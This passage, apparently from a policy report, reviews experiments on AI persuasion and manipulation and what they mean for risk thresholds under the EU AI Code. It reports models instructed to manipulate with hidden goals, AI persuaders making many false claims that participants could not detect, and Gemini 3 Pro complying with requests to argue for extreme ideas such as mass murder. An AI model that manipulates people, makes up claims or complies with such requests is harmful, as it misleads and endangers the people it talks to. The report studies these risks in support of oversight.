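Participants discussed a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one option. Another third talked with a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use specific manipulative tactics. The rest talked with a model that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive anyone or make up information. Afterwards, participants could act on their choice, for example by giving up some of their bonus payment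 for it.

| Topic | Effect on beliefs, compared with the cards | Effect on actions, compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the model changed more minds | More people would sign a petition, with no significant effect on donations |
| Finance | Both versions changed more minds, and the one told to manipulate did more to strengthen existing views | More people staked bonus money, with no significant effect on requests for professional advice |
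| Health | The version told to manipulate got more people to switch, while the other was worse than the cards at strengthening existing views | No significant effect |

The health results may be due as much to the cards as to the model. Participants believed the cards came from focus groups, which may have made the cards unusually convincing. They also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other topics.

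Results also differed by country. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to act on health and policy questions, even though their views had strengthened less. Google DeepMind had tested only people in the UK for its November report, so that report's results may not hold elsewhere.

In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of eight listed tactics in 30.3% of its responses when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when not, yet the two versions changed people's minds at about the same rate. This is the most useful finding for anyone designing a threshold, because a developer that only counted tactics would have rated one version far more dangerous than the other despite their similar effect on beliefs. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less change in belief, and disparaging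 other groups with more. These last results are tentative because Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested.

For ethical reasons, the studies involved no real harm. They measured effects on individuals, not on groups or societies. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't test whether people could use the model to produce propaganda.

### AI against expert persuaders

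*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively, a stronger baseline than flashcards. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

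| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | About eight hours of paid research on topics they chose | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 5.9 |

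Most of these persuaders could also win bonuses of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. With the AI's effect estimated separately for each study, its lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement wasn't statistically significant.

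The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very poor at telling when a partner was making things up. Tests of tendencies can miss this kind of persuasion. The eight tactics that Akbulut and colleagues counted include false promises and false urgency, but not ordinary false statistics, so a model could make a large number of claims, many of them wrong, and still appear fairly harmless on such a test.

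But if the claims are true, it isn't obvious that anyone has been manipulated. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people sound reasons and lets them think. Measuring whether people changed their minds doesn't show which of the two occurred, so they call their measure "persuasive efficacy". In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

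In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children, then chose how much of a real £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The models in these experiments came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Of the four developers, only Google DeepMind is known to have published the wording of a manipulation threshold.

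### How quickly the effects faded

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated their views again, typically about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave. OpenAI's 2024 voice study had also found effects close to zero, after only a week.

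One conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but a chatbot that people use every day can return to a subject many times. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

The other big unknown is how many people these conversations would reach. The policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, so persuading a million voters one by one would take about 233,000 hours, or roughly 130 people working full-time for a year. An AI model removes the need for this labour, but each voter would still have to spend 14 minutes in conversation, which the study participants volunteered and were paid to do. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach can matter more than persuasiveness when trying to influence large populations.

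### Whether models agree to persuade

A very persuasive model does less damage if it refuses harmful requests. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a post by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests of whether models would try to persuade someone of dangerous ideas. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases on clearly harmful topics. In later tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including ones about mass murder.

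Google DeepMind's own evidence looks more favorable. Its outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. FAR.AI's result may differ because it asked specifically for persuasion.

The company with the clearest manipulation threshold had the model that refused least in FAR.AI's comparison. This is consistent with its framework, which requires safeguards against manipulation only when a model reaches the threshold. A threshold by itself is therefore a poor guide to how a model below it behaves. OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their models' refusals even though their voluntary policies had no manipulation threshold.

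### What monitoring could add

Monitoring after release, which OpenAI suggested as an alternative to testing, came up at the fourth meeting of the Code's taskforce of signatories on July 17, 2026. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office discussed how information about models' real-world use and behaviour could support monitoring and the assessment of systemic risks. Such information could "complement" evaluations before release.

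Data on real use could provide much of the information the experiments lack. A developer can see how long people talk to its model, how often they return to a political subject, and whether many accounts are pushing the same message. It can't easily see whether anyone changed their mind, or what happens after a customer copies the model's text to another platform. Experiments and monitoring measure different things, so OpenAI's preference for monitoring is a weak reason to skip the experiments.

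### Is manipulation too hard to measure?

This no longer holds up well as a claim about persuasive effect. Google DeepMind tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro on people during development. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory included persuasion and manipulation among the seven areas it assessed in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). OpenAI itself had run experiments with human participants on GPT-4o before it switched to quicker tests.

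The cost isn't prohibitive either. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, paying 610 people for half an hour would cost less than £4,000, before fees and staff time. The total would be higher if results from one country or subject don't carry over to others, as the nine studies suggest, but it would still be tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

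A stronger version of the objection is that nobody knows which result should count as dangerous. OpenAI tracks a risk only if tests for it measure the potential for severe harm, and no one has shown that a 13-point shift in a paid conversation indicates such potential. This is a fair reason for OpenAI to leave persuasion out of its Tracked Categories, at least for now.

It is a weaker answer to the Code, which calls for tiers based on measurable capabilities and doesn't require proof of the exact point at which harm begins. Tiers for cyber offence also lack that proof, since nobody has shown that disaster starts when a model can solve a 40-hour hacking challenge.

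A developer could, for example, set one tier where a model out-persuades trained human experts. Evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues indicates that current models have already reached that tier, so the Code would require a higher one. The higher tier might start where a model beats experts even at human speed, or where its persuasive effect is still large after six months. Both thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but a developer could test for either with existing methods.

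### Is the harm too small or too slow?

The experiments show very little about how severe the harm from manipulation could be. No participant had more than a few pounds at stake, which is far below what OpenAI counts as severe harm. A developer with such a threshold can still say that nobody has shown manipulation to meet it, but that argument doesn't help a signatory under the Code, which sets no minimum level of harm.

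In the follow-up survey, most of the change in opinion had disappeared within a year, which somewhat supports the argument that people can recover from manipulation.

But the fading didn't undo what people had done while the effect lasted. Donors who gave more after talking to the AI were no more generous months later, though the charity kept the first donation. Similarly, a campaign that reached people in the last week before an election would need its effect to last only a few days, and the result would stand for years. The fading is therefore a good reason to worry less about lasting indoctrination, but it offers little reassurance about decisions that people make by a deadline and can't easily reverse.

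These experiments are also poor evidence about the other group in the Code's definition, high-stakes decision-makers, because none of them tested people in such positions. A model could do harm by deceiving one minister at the right moment, even without a large audience or a lasting effect. The nearest evidence is that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Knowledge seems to help people resist persuasion a little, but ministers also have advisers and time to check claims, so the result may not apply to them.

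Google DeepMind uses the argument about speed more convincingly. In version 3.1, it says that the "lower velocity" of harm from manipulation, and society's ability to defend itself, count against security measures that would seriously slow innovation. It still recommends the same level of security for a highly manipulative model as for one that helps with cyberattacks or CBRN weapons. If manipulation does its damage slowly, a developer has a reason to choose lighter safeguards, but it can still set a threshold and test whether models reach it.
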